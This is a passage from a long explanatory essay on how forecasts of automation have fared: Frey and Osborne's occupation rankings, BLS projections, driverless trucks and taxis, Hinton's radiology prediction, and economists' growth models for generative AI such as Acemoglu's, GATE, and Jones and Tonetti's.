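
Frey and Osborne's ranking therefore gave some indication of which jobs would grow slowly, but that doesn't prove that automation was the reason. Their low-risk occupations include most jobs in health care, education and management, which grow as populations age and incomes rise. Many high-risk jobs were also easy to move abroad. Extending the growth trends of the 2000s would have predicted much of the same pattern.

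Workers do not necessarily lose their jobs when their occupation grows slowly. Georgieff and Milanez found that people with little education had become more concentrated in high-risk occupations, but their employment rate had not fallen relative to other groups. The number of people with little education had declined about as fast as demand for their labor, because older workers retired and younger people stayed in school longer.

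More recently, *AI Exposure Predicts Unemployment Risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) used state unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2020 to test whether published scores of exposure to AI could predict which occupations would lose workers. The individual scores predicted unemployment poorly. A statistical model that combined several of them did much better, perhaps because each score captured a different aspect of the technology.

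### The government's own projections

Every year or two, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. Its method differs from Frey and Osborne's at almost every step. The Bureau first projects the population, the labour force and total output, assuming that the economy will be close to full employment. It divides output among industries using an input-output table, a tool Leontief developed, and works out how many workers each industry will need. It then divides those workers among occupations, and its analysts adjust the shares for new technology and other changes.

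Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, 20% of them clerks, and the Bureau expects it to grow to 1,100. If analysts think software will cut the clerks' share to 18%, the projection is 198 clerks, a fall of 1%. Because the calculation includes growth in demand, the Bureau avoids Leontief and Duchin's error of holding demand fixed. The weakness is the adjustment for technology, which usually starts from past trends. Frey and Osborne pointed out that the projections assumed normal technological progress and no breakthroughs.

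The Bureau's projections for 2008–18 were fairly accurate for the economy and for large groups of occupations. The Bureau expected 166.2 million jobs in 2018, and there were 161.0 million. It expected 11.5% of all jobs to be in occupations that earlier computers had affected, and 11.4% were. Handel saw no reason to think the projections systematically underestimated job losses.

That conclusion is hard to defend for individual occupations. For 26 occupations for which Handel gives comparable figures, the Bureau projected an average change, up or down, of about 10%. The actual average was about 16%, and the typical projection missed by about 13 percentage points. The Bureau expected none of them to shrink by more than 11%, but five shrank by more than 20%. It also missed large increases. For example, it projected 13% growth for statisticians, but their number almost doubled.

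The Bureau assumed too little change in both directions, and the errors largely cancelled out. New technology was only one reason for the errors. Handel attributes most of the fall in programmers' employment to offshoring, and most of the fall in telemarketers' employment to do-not-call registries and caller ID. An analyst who had studied only automation would also have missed these declines.

The projections for 2019–29 already have the same fault. The Bureau expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 9%, from 214,000 to 194,000. By 2024 it had fallen to about 121,000, partly because employers now give much of the same work to people they call software developers. The Bureau expected the number of customer service representatives to fall from 3.0 million to 2.96 million by 2029, but there were only about 2.8 million in 2024. Total employment, meanwhile, had already passed the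 level projected for 2029.

The Bureau's method has clearly worked better than a list of automatable jobs for a government planning its budget. Its projections are worst for the occupations that change most, so it is less reliable for a student choosing a career.

### Generative AI and the tasks that seemed safe

Frey and Osborne reconsidered their forecast in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. According to the Oxford Martin School, where both worked, they thought generative AI had widened the range of work that computers could do, especially work that people could do remotely. But they expected the three obstacles they had identified in 2013 to persist unless there were further breakthroughs. They thought people would still value meeting in person, and employers would still have someone check for errors. Osborne expected firms to use generative AI mainly where mistakes would do little harm,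 as in customer service, rather than for driving.

Frey and Osborne also changed their view of who would be affected. In 2013 they expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers. They later argued that generative AI would make many jobs easier for people with fewer skills, which could expose skilled workers to more competition and lower their pay. Frey told Fortune (2023) that in creative work the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs".

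Mathematics has since become the clearest counterexample. Frey and Osborne had given mathematicians a score of 4.7%, because developing new principles requires originality. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof was a breakthrough, but a person guided the early stages, so it did not show that AI could automate a mathematician's whole job.

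Persuasion was another of the nine traits that were supposed to protect a job, and the 2013 paper stated that computers would not soon master it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Computers also now write much of the software at leading AI companies, although the 2013 paper estimated software developers' risk of automation at between 4% and 13%.

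Frey and Osborne therefore got the order of the waves largely wrong. Computers became capable of originality and persuasion, which Frey and Osborne had placed last, before robots could match the manual skill of a cleaner or a plumber. Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that thinking would be easier to automate than seeing and moving has been a better guide. Frey and Osborne had good reasons for their view in 2013, when chatbots could not hold a convincing conversation, but they took the weaknesses of existing programs as a sign of what would stay difficult.

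Music shows why such an error about capability may have little effect on jobs at first. The 2013 estimate gave composers a 1.5% probability of automation. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3% of what people play.

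Frey has become more sceptical about the economic effects of AI, even as its abilities have grown, and now expects less from it than most of the people who build it. In May 2026 he predicted that AI would raise productivity growth less than computers did in the boom of 1995–2004, because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided.

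## Drivers and radiologists

In 2003 three American economists published a table of tasks that computers could and could not easily take over, with truck driving and medical diagnosis among those that people would keep. By 2016 well-known technologists were predicting that truck drivers and radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, would soon have little work. Computers learned to do more than the economists expected, but this changed employment more slowly than the technologists predicted.

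### Tasks that follow rules

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane wanted to explain why the spread of computers had raised demand for college graduates. Because computers carry out stored instructions, they called a task, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel-finishing line, "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. They called driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque "nonroutine" because nobody could write down exactly how people do them. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell" and gave a driver's skill as one of his examples.

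Their model treats computers as perfect substitutes for people in routine tasks. If *R* is routine labour, *C* is computers and *N* is nonroutine labour, then output is

*Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1−β) × *N*^β

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine work matters. Take β = ½, and suppose that a unit of computing costs 0.50. Routine workers can earn no more than the computers that could replace them, so their wage is also 0.50. In this example nonroutine workers earn 0.50 too. If the price of computing halves, the routine wage falls to 0.25. Firms then use four times as much routine input for each nonroutine worker, and the nonroutine wage doubles to 1.00. Some routine workers respond by moving into nonroutine work.

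This theory explained the recent past well. Routine work declined from the 1970s onwards, mainly in the industries that computerised fastest, and the model accounted for about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Its usefulness for prediction depended on computers continuing to need explicit rules. Autor and colleagues were aware of this. They wrote that creative and flexible thinking did not "(yet)" lend itself to computers, and mentioned in a footnote that other researchers were developing pattern-recognition software.

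### A left turn across traffic

Levy and Murnane expanded the driving example in their 2004 book. A driver turning left across traffic has to judge the size, position and danger of oncoming cars, trees, billboards and perhaps a traffic policeman. They concluded that putting this knowledge into software was "at present enormously difficult" except in highly structured situations (quoted in Memex's *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*). In another passage, they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could reproduce what the driver does (quoted in *Automation and the Non-workforce*).

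In March 2004 the US Defense Department's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered less than 8 miles of the roughly 140-mile course. Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005. By 2010 Google's engineers had completed ten 100-mile routes on ordinary California roads, including the middle of San Francisco. According to Memex, a route did not count if the person in the driver's seat touched the wheel or the brakes.

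Erik Brynjolfsson, who had not expected machines to manage the left turn, co-wrote a 2011 book that used it to show how fast computers were improving. *What Clever Robots Mean for Jobs* (Aeppel, 2015) reported that Levy was unhappy about being singled out. Levy still thought, correctly, that driving would be automated more slowly than many people predicted.

The economist Daniel Susskind argued in 2018 that task-based models had often underestimated machines. He noted that a type of driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 paper, and that by 2018 several technologies could diagnose health problems. His criticism is fair about what machines can do, though the 2005 car drove through an empty desert and could not have managed city traffic. Economists also had no method for predicting when computers would become able to do more tasks. They had accurately described the computers of their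 time, but many readers took the description as a list of jobs safe from automation.

### How machine learning got round Polanyi's paradox

In 2014 Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of automating skills that people cannot put into words. He described two ways round it, one of which is to simplify the surroundings until simple rules are enough, as engineers do in factories. The mining company Rio Tinto did something similar at its iron ore mines in the Australian Outback, where the public does not use the roads. Self-driving trucks were working there by 2015, years before any ran commercially on an American highway.

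The other way is machine learning, in which a program works out a pattern from examples. Suppose recordings of thousands of left turns show that drivers go ahead in 10% of four-second gaps between oncoming cars, 50% of six-second gaps and 90% of eight-second gaps. A program can fit a curve to these figures by adjusting two numbers, then estimate that drivers would accept a seven-second gap about 75% of the time. No driver has to explain how they judge a gap. A real system adjusts millions of numbers and uses data from cameras, radar and lasers. Its engineers want safe turns rather than typical ones, so they also add simulated traffic and further tests.

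Frey and Osborne relied on this development in 2013 when they labelled whole occupations as automatable. Autor was less sure how far it would go. He thought the results of machine learning were uneven and pointed out in 2015 that Google's car depended on detailed maps people had prepared in advance. His caution about timing was sensible, but driverless taxis now make left turns across city traffic every day.

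### Promised dates for driverless cars

Once the first cars worked, technologists and carmakers began to announce dates. The table gives some of the best-known forecasts.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people would ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
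| Henrik Christensen, roboticist | 2015 | Most truck drivers would not have those jobs in ten years | The number of truck drivers rose |
| John Leonard, roboticist | 2015 | Driverless cars would not manage busy city streets in his lifetime | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | Ford would put cars without steering wheels into ride services in 2021 | Ford stopped funding its driverless-car venture in 2022 |
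| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars within five years | Almost none were |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020 | Tesla began paid rides in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Because these forecasts are famous, they probably overstate how wrong technologists were on average, but most of the errors are in the same direction. Heads of companies also had a reason to give early dates, since they were raising money and competing for engineers. Christensen and Leonard, both academics whom Aeppel interviewed for the same article, made opposite mistakes. Leonard, then 49, had filmed his commute to collect situations that would confuse a computer, including a left turn in traffic. He compared a ride in Google's car to the Wright brothers' first flight, which took place decades before air travel changed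 the economy.

The optimists thought a successful demonstration meant the work was nearly done. In about 2013, Sebastian Thrun, the head of Google's self-driving car project, estimated that its car could go about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake. At that rate, an American driving 13,500 miles a year would have one about every four years.

### Forecasts of lost driving jobs

Many forecasts of unemployment among drivers assumed that the promised dates were right. A June 2016 *Wall Street Journal* article, quoted in The Loop's *What's next for artificial intelligence* (2016), said of the millions of people who drive trucks, "Very soon, however, all those jobs could disappear." That December the White House published a report on AI and the economy, which The Journalist's Resource summarised as predicting that self-driving vehicles would replace 2 to 3 million American drivers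 over 15 years. The report itself said only that the technology might threaten or substantially alter these jobs.

Most of the replies came from people who studied the work. In ITIF's *Here's Where Jobs Will Be Lost When Robots Drive Trucks* (2017), Rob Atkinson, president of a Washington think tank, pointed out that truckers also unload goods and back into tight spaces, which he called "really, really hard" for a robot. Gittleman and Monaco concluded in *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020) that the media had overstated the threat that millions of jobs would soon be lost. They argued that long-distance driving would be much easier to automate than local delivery, where most drivers work. The sociologist Steve Viscelli had estimated in 2018 that about 294,000 long-distance jobs were at risk.

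In *Is a Driverless Future Also Jobless?* (2019), Groshen, MacDuffie and colleagues accepted that driverless vehicles could eliminate 1.3 to 2.3 million jobs, but projected the losses over 30 years. The upper figure averages about 77,000 jobs a year, in an economy where well over a million people leave or lose a job every week. The two sides therefore disagreed more about how quickly jobs would disappear than about how many eventually would.

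### Robotaxis, trucks and drivers in 2026

Waymo's commercial robotaxi service reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put the fleet at about 4,000 cars in October. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would require doubling the fleet in ten weeks, and 20,000 by the end of 2027.

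Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. A full-time driver might manage 20 rides a day, so the cars did the work of roughly 2,500 people in a state with hundreds of thousands of ride-hailing drivers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, compared with about 39% for human drivers working for Uber and similar services in California in 2018.

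Trucks are much further behind. Aurora, a leading American developer, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that its autonomous trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026. A long-haul driver covers about 100,000 miles a year, so this is four or five years' work for one person. By then, one freight company had agreed to buy 500 vehicles that use Aurora's system. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's manufacturing partner hopes to be building trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. Aurora's competitor Kodiak had not yet started driverless long-haul service in September. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had finished 93% of its safety case, the documented argument that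 its trucks are safe enough.

The number of drivers has grown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.68 million heavy-truck drivers in May 2015 and 2.07 million in May 2024, an increase of 23%, which is about twice the growth in total employment. The Bureau's estimate of jobs for taxi drivers, ride-hailing drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 234,000 in 2014 to 370,000 in 2018, because apps such as Uber made rides cheaper and easier to order. These figures miss many people who drive part-time, and later figures use different categories, so the data cannot show small losses to robotaxis in cities such as San Francisco.

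Christensen's forecast therefore failed completely. The White House forecast runs to 2031. Even if Aurora's partner builds 1,000 trucks in each of the next five years and each truck replaces three drivers, 15,000 jobs would be lost, less than 1% of the total. Production would have to grow very quickly for that forecast to be nearly right.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, did much of the research behind modern machine learning. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*). He thought it was obvious that machine learning would do better than radiologists within five years (by 2021), though he allowed that it might take ten (until 2026).

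Hinton's statement combined a forecast of what the software would be able to do with career advice. The advice made sense only if hospitals would adopt the software quickly and then need fewer radiologists, and he gave no separate argument for either assumption.

Three economists at the same university, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, answered in their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*. They agreed that computers would become very good at finding disease in images, but said radiologists would still choose which scan a patient needs, guide procedures that use live images, interpret the software's output for other doctors, help train it on new equipment, and overrule it when they had information it lacked. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, predicted that radiologists who used AI would replace those who did not.

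A small Canadian study published in 2013 found that radiologists at three hospitals spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. If software halved that time, each radiologist would save 18% of the working day and could handle about 22% more patients (1 ÷ 0.82). If software did all the interpretation, each could handle about 56% more. Hospitals would still need as many radiologists if the number of patients grew by the same percentage.

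### What the software can do

The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 AI tools for radiology by early 2026, about three quarters of all the AI medical devices on its list. Most perform one narrow task, such as flagging a possible stroke so that a doctor looks at the scan sooner.

Some of the evidence for these tools is very good. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In a trial of about 106,000 women there, software rated half of the women's scans for risk and sent most of them to a single reader. Radiologists found 29% more cancers in this half than in the other, with 44% fewer readings. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reported that software predicted the findings of chest X-rays more accurately than most of the radiologists in its experiment. Yet showing radiologists the software's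 predictions did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave those predictions too little weight.

Other tests were less favourable. In 2018 researchers found that a program trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from some hospitals did noticeably worse on X-rays from another. In September 2025 the best general AI model tested on 50 difficult scans diagnosed 30% of them, compared with 45% for trainee radiologists and 83% for qualified ones. Two months later a newer model reached 51%.

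By the end of Hinton's ten years, software could identify several specific findings better than most radiologists, but nobody had shown that it read the full range of scans better than they did. His forecast about capability was therefore partly right, though many people quote it as a complete failure.

Radiologists have also adopted AI tools, after a slow start. In a 2020 American survey, only about 30% used any AI. Dans writes in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (2026) that nearly all radiologists now use AI every day. That may include software that only sorts the queue of scans, so it doesn't mean that AI makes most diagnoses.

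### Radiologists' numbers and pay

The number of radiologists who treat patients under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, rose by 17% from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Dans puts the rise in demand for radiologists since Hinton's forecast at 26%. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Average pay was about $520,000 that year, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over the same period, so real pay rose by about 9%.

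Other countries are short of radiologists too. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that Britain had 29% fewer than it needed in 2024, and expected the gap to reach 39% by 2029. Professional bodies have an interest in reporting shortages, but the long waits for scan results in Britain support the claim of a shortage there.

American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, the last trainees would have qualified in about 2021. By 2026 the country would have lost five years of recruits, or roughly 5,500 people, about 15% of the profession. A wrong forecast of this kind does more harm when training is long, because hospitals cannot quickly replace the missing specialists.

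Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, September 2026) reported that Hinton admitted the prediction about jobs had been wrong. In another 2025 interview, Hinton argued that health care can absorb large gains in efficiency because people would happily use several times as much of it at the same cost. The economists had made a similar argument about demand.

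### Rare cases

A program that learns from examples does worst where it has few of them, as with rare diseases in radiology and strange events on the road in driving. Because fatal crashes are rare, it also takes a long time to prove that driverless cars are safe. About 1.1 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Driverless cars with the same death rate would still have about a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so a company would need that many miles with no deaths to show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

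This obstacle is already weakening. Waymo has thousands of cars and passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. It opened fully in San Francisco almost four years after opening in Phoenix, but in September 2026 it started service in three cities at once. In radiology, the rise from 30% to 51% on hard cases within two months suggests general models may learn to handle unusual scans sooner than tools built for one disease.

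### Regulation, liability and payment

Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that California did not issue its first permits to test driverless heavy trucks until August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. Texas passed a law allowing driverless vehicles in 2017, but companies did not run driverless freight there commercially until 2025, so at least in Texas, the main obstacle for most of that time was the technology rather than regulation. Regulation will matter more as the trucks improve, because long-distance freight has to cross state borders.

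For radiologists, regulation is a stronger explanation. American law requires a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, and the authorities have approved most other tools only as aids to a doctor. The doctor who signs the report is also liable for mistakes, which gives hospitals a reason to keep employing radiologists. In a neighbouring field, however, the Food and Drug Administration authorised software in 2018 that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, and the company that made it accepted liability for its errors. Governments and insurers could extend this arrangement to simple scans if trials showed that the software was safe. Robotaxi operators already accept liability in this way because their cars have no driver.

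Payment rules affect how fast hospitals buy software. Medicare began paying extra for an early type of mammogram software in 2002, and by 2012 American clinics used it for more than 80% of screening mammograms. A large study in 2015 found that it had not made readings more accurate. It did not replace radiologists either, because they still had to read every scan. Better software would probably spread at least as fast if insurers paid for it.

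### More scans and more journeys

Economists usually prefer demand as the explanation. American hospitals and clinics performed about 93 million CT scans in 2023, roughly 30% more than in 2007. Cheaper and faster imaging contributed, but the population also grew and aged, and insured patients rarely see the full price, so the increase is poor evidence of how many extra scans AI would cause. Long queues are better evidence, since they show that doctors already want more scans than radiologists can read.

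The supply of radiologic technologists, the staff who operate the scanners, also limits the number of scans. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of them. Jones cites data from the firm Lightcast that put this roughly 600 below the number expected for a labour market of its size. Jones works on a programme that trains such staff, so he has a reason to stress the shortage. But a hospital without enough people to take images gains little from software that reads them faster.

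Growing demand protects truck drivers' jobs less than radiologists'. A driverless truck handles the whole highway journey, so extra freight creates work for people only at the ends of the route, in loading, local delivery and repairs. Radiology software does only part of a radiologist's job, so extra scans still create work for radiologists. If the software could interpret and sign off ordinary scans by itself, more scanning would no longer guarantee them more work. Even then, British hospitals have such a large backlog that they could automate much of the reading before they needed fewer radiologists. A country without a backlog would see the effect on hiring much sooner.

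## Forecasts of generative AI's effects since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months banks, economists and AI researchers published estimates of how generative AI, which produces text, code and images, would affect the economy. Most of their deadlines fall between 2030 and 2035, so nobody can yet say who was right, but readers can see how each estimate was made and check some of its assumptions.

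### The published growth forecasts

Cunningham collected 14 growth forecasts in November 2025. The table shows ten of them, as percentage points added to annual growth.

| Forecaster | Date | Quantity | Extra points a year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | US labour productivity | 1.5 | Ten years after wide adoption |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 | Output, in their optimistic case | 2.8 | Ten years |
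| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | Output, if AI can do all work within 20 years | About 16 | Scenario |
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | US TFP | 0.07 | To 2034 |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | Productivity | 0.7–1.3 | To 2034 |
| OECD | December 2024 | US TFP | 0.25–0.6 | To about 2034 |
| European Central Bank economists | March 2025 | Euro-area TFP | 0.3 | To about 2035 |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | March 2025 | World output | About 27 | By 2035 |
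| IMF | April 2025 | European productivity | 0.2 | To about 2030 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | US GDP | 0.15 | To 2035 |

Cunningham lists 18 percentage points for Korinek and Suh and 30 for GATE, but these are total growth rates, so the table subtracts ordinary growth of about 2% from the first and 3% from the second. The rows also measure different things. Goldman Sachs forecast 1.5 extra points a year for American labour productivity, but a 7% gain in world output over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year. The ten years start at "widespread adoption", which Goldman Sachs did not date, so its forecast has no fixed deadline.

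Most of the economists' forecasts add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. AI developers have published fewer detailed forecasts, and their numbers mostly come from interviews. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that the American economy might be growing by 3 to 5% a year within about five years. Dario Amodei described a possible future with 10% growth when he gave his warning about jobs that May. Clark's lower figure is about one point above normal growth, which is within the range of most economists' forecasts. Korinek, an economist, has published a scenario with growth far above Clark's figures.

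The agreement among economists is weaker evidence than it looks because many of them used the same method and even the same inputs. Economists at the European Central Bank and the IMF adapted Acemoglu's framework, and those at the IMF kept his main numbers. Penn Wharton also used his estimate of how much exposed work firms could profitably automate. Among the more optimistic forecasters, the Bank for International Settlements assumed an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth because Goldman Sachs and Baily et al. had published similar figures.

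### How Acemoglu reached 0.7%

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. If a task makes up 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy saves about 0.1%. The gain in total factor productivity is therefore the share of the economy that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving.

Acemoglu needed four numbers:

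- **Exposure:** AI could do or speed up about 20% of tasks, weighted by pay. This came from a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania.
- **Profitability:** firms would find it worth automating 23% of those tasks within ten years. This came from a study of computer vision.
- **Labour savings:** AI would cut the labour cost of an automated task by 27%, the average result of an experiment on writing and a study of customer support.
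- **Labour share:** labour accounts for about 57% of the cost of a task.

Multiplying these figures gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071, or a 0.71% rise in TFP over ten years. The estimate is 0.66% in a later version of the paper. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, and he lowered it to about 0.53% to allow for harder ones. GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP, since higher productivity encourages firms to invest.

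The next table changes one input at a time. The alternative values are illustrative, except for the exposed share of the economy, which Penn Wharton estimated at about 40%.

| Assumption | Gain in TFP over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.7% |
| 40% of tasks exposed instead of 20% | 1.4% |
| 60% of exposed tasks worth automating instead of 23% | 1.8% |
| Labour savings of 50% instead of 27% | 1.3% |
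| Labour share of 53% instead of 57% | 0.7% |
| The first three changes together | 6.8% |

None of these changes alone makes a small effect large, but three moderate changes together raise the estimate almost tenfold, to about 0.7 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got nearly the same figure, 0.68 points, by applying Acemoglu's formula to their own reading of the evidence. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with Anthropic's, which come from records of how people use Claude. With Anthropic's inputs, the formula gives 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. But people mostly use Claude for tasks it helps with, so those records probably overstate the savings on ordinary work.

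Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek made a similar calculation a year before Acemoglu. They assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work made up 60% of the economy, which gives an 18% productivity gain across the economy. Their 30% is close to Acemoglu's 27% saving per task, so almost all of the difference between the two forecasts comes from how much work each assumed AI would affect.

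### Which of the inputs have aged

The 23% figure is now the most outdated. The computer-vision study estimated the cost of building a separate system for each task, a cost few firms could justify. A general language model needs much less preparation for each new task, and the price of using one has fallen steeply since 2024. The 20% figure rests on judgements about what language models could do in early 2023, before AI agents could carry out long programming tasks by themselves. The 27% figure comes from assistants that helped a person with each step, but Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that he had found a small group of users who now automate whole processes with agents.

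Acemoglu has hardly changed his forecast. In a June 2026 interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he put the ten-year gain at about 0.55% and the share of tasks that firms would profitably automate at about 5%. He argued that automation raises productivity substantially only when the machine is far cheaper or better than the worker, after counting the costs of fitting it into the business. In his view, very large gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, and he doubted that it was near.

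His doubt rests on a distinction, explained in AI Frontiers, between easy and hard tasks. An easy task has a clear measure of success and a simple connection between actions and results. Diagnosing a cough or teaching a class has neither, so an AI system can only imitate the average person. AI's recent mathematical proofs fit this distinction, because a computer can check every step of a proof. AI's success at persuading people is harder to reconcile with it, since no simple rule connects an argument to a change of mind. Korinek rejects this division and treats difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI able to do harder tasks as computing power grows.

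Evidence on adoption still supports Acemoglu's forecast. AI Frontiers, citing Census Bureau data, reported in May 2026 that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors had adopted AI, and judged that the sceptics were "winning on points". These figures show only how quickly firms have adopted AI so far, and his forecast runs for another eight years.

A more basic objection is that the formula leaves out the most important ways AI might raise growth. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that productivity growth might double if more scientific fields could make progress by using large amounts of computing power, and that Acemoglu dismisses such effects far too quickly. The formula does leave them out. Even if AI did every task at no labour cost, the four numbers would multiply to 57%, a one-time gain worth less than 5% a year over a decade. The approximation is unreliable for such large changes, but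 by choosing it Acemoglu ruled out growth that keeps speeding up, whatever inputs he used.

### The GATE model and growth of 30%

Epoch AI's model, set out in *GATE* (2025), includes the feedback that Acemoglu's formula omits. It has three parts, which run in a loop:

1. Investment in chips, data centres and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
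2. Compute used to train AI determines which tasks it can do, and compute used to run it determines how many digital workers are available for those tasks.
3. Digital workers, people and other capital produce output, and the economy invests part of that output in more compute.

An example shows why this loop can produce such fast growth. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each make one unit a year, and a digital worker who can do any job costs two units to build. If the economy invests 20% of its output, it can build ten digital workers in the first year, so output grows by 10%. The next year it produces 110 units, invests 22 and builds 11 more digital workers. If better chips halve the cost of a digital worker, growth doubles to 20%. Ordinary economies cannot grow this way, because machines need people to work with them and the number of people grows slowly.

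Under the model's default settings, world economic growth reaches 30% a year by 2035. According to Cunningham, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. In another run, growth is 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

These results depend on some generous assumptions. A single planner makes all investment decisions, knows how AI will develop, and aims to maximise everyone's consumption over time. Such a planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is roughly a fifth of world output and more than ten times what companies actually invested. Users can add uncertainty about AI's progress, which would make the planner more cautious. The model also ranks all tasks on one scale of difficulty, without distinguishing manual from mental work, and leaves out possible shortages of training data.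 It does include some obstacles, such as limited energy and the cost of expanding quickly, and users can add a fixed supply of land.

Ege Erdil, the lead author, said he did not expect 30% growth himself, because he thinks it will take longer to arrive and because the model may be wrong. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) presented the results as a case for moderate optimism. An earlier review by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), rated explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI automated nearly all work. They warned against high confidence, partly because the models were being applied to conditions far outside any that economists had observed.

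### Bottlenecks

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model in which automation also feeds back into research, but growth is much slower because of bottlenecks, which they call weak links. A weak link can make a whole system fail, however good the other parts are. The usual example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

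In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines could suddenly do some group of tasks in unlimited quantity. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies, and unlimited wheels add nothing. At σ = 1 or more, unlimited output of one task would be enough to make total output unlimited.

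Software is about 2% of the American economy. With σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by 2%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, which they put at one third of the economy. The result depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (their main assumption) | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 238% |

This example keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, so it gives no new work to the half of all labour that is no longer needed in its old job. If those workers moved into the remaining human work and were equally good at it, the labour available there would double. With σ = 0.3 and capital earning a third of income, output would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%. The full model does let workers move.

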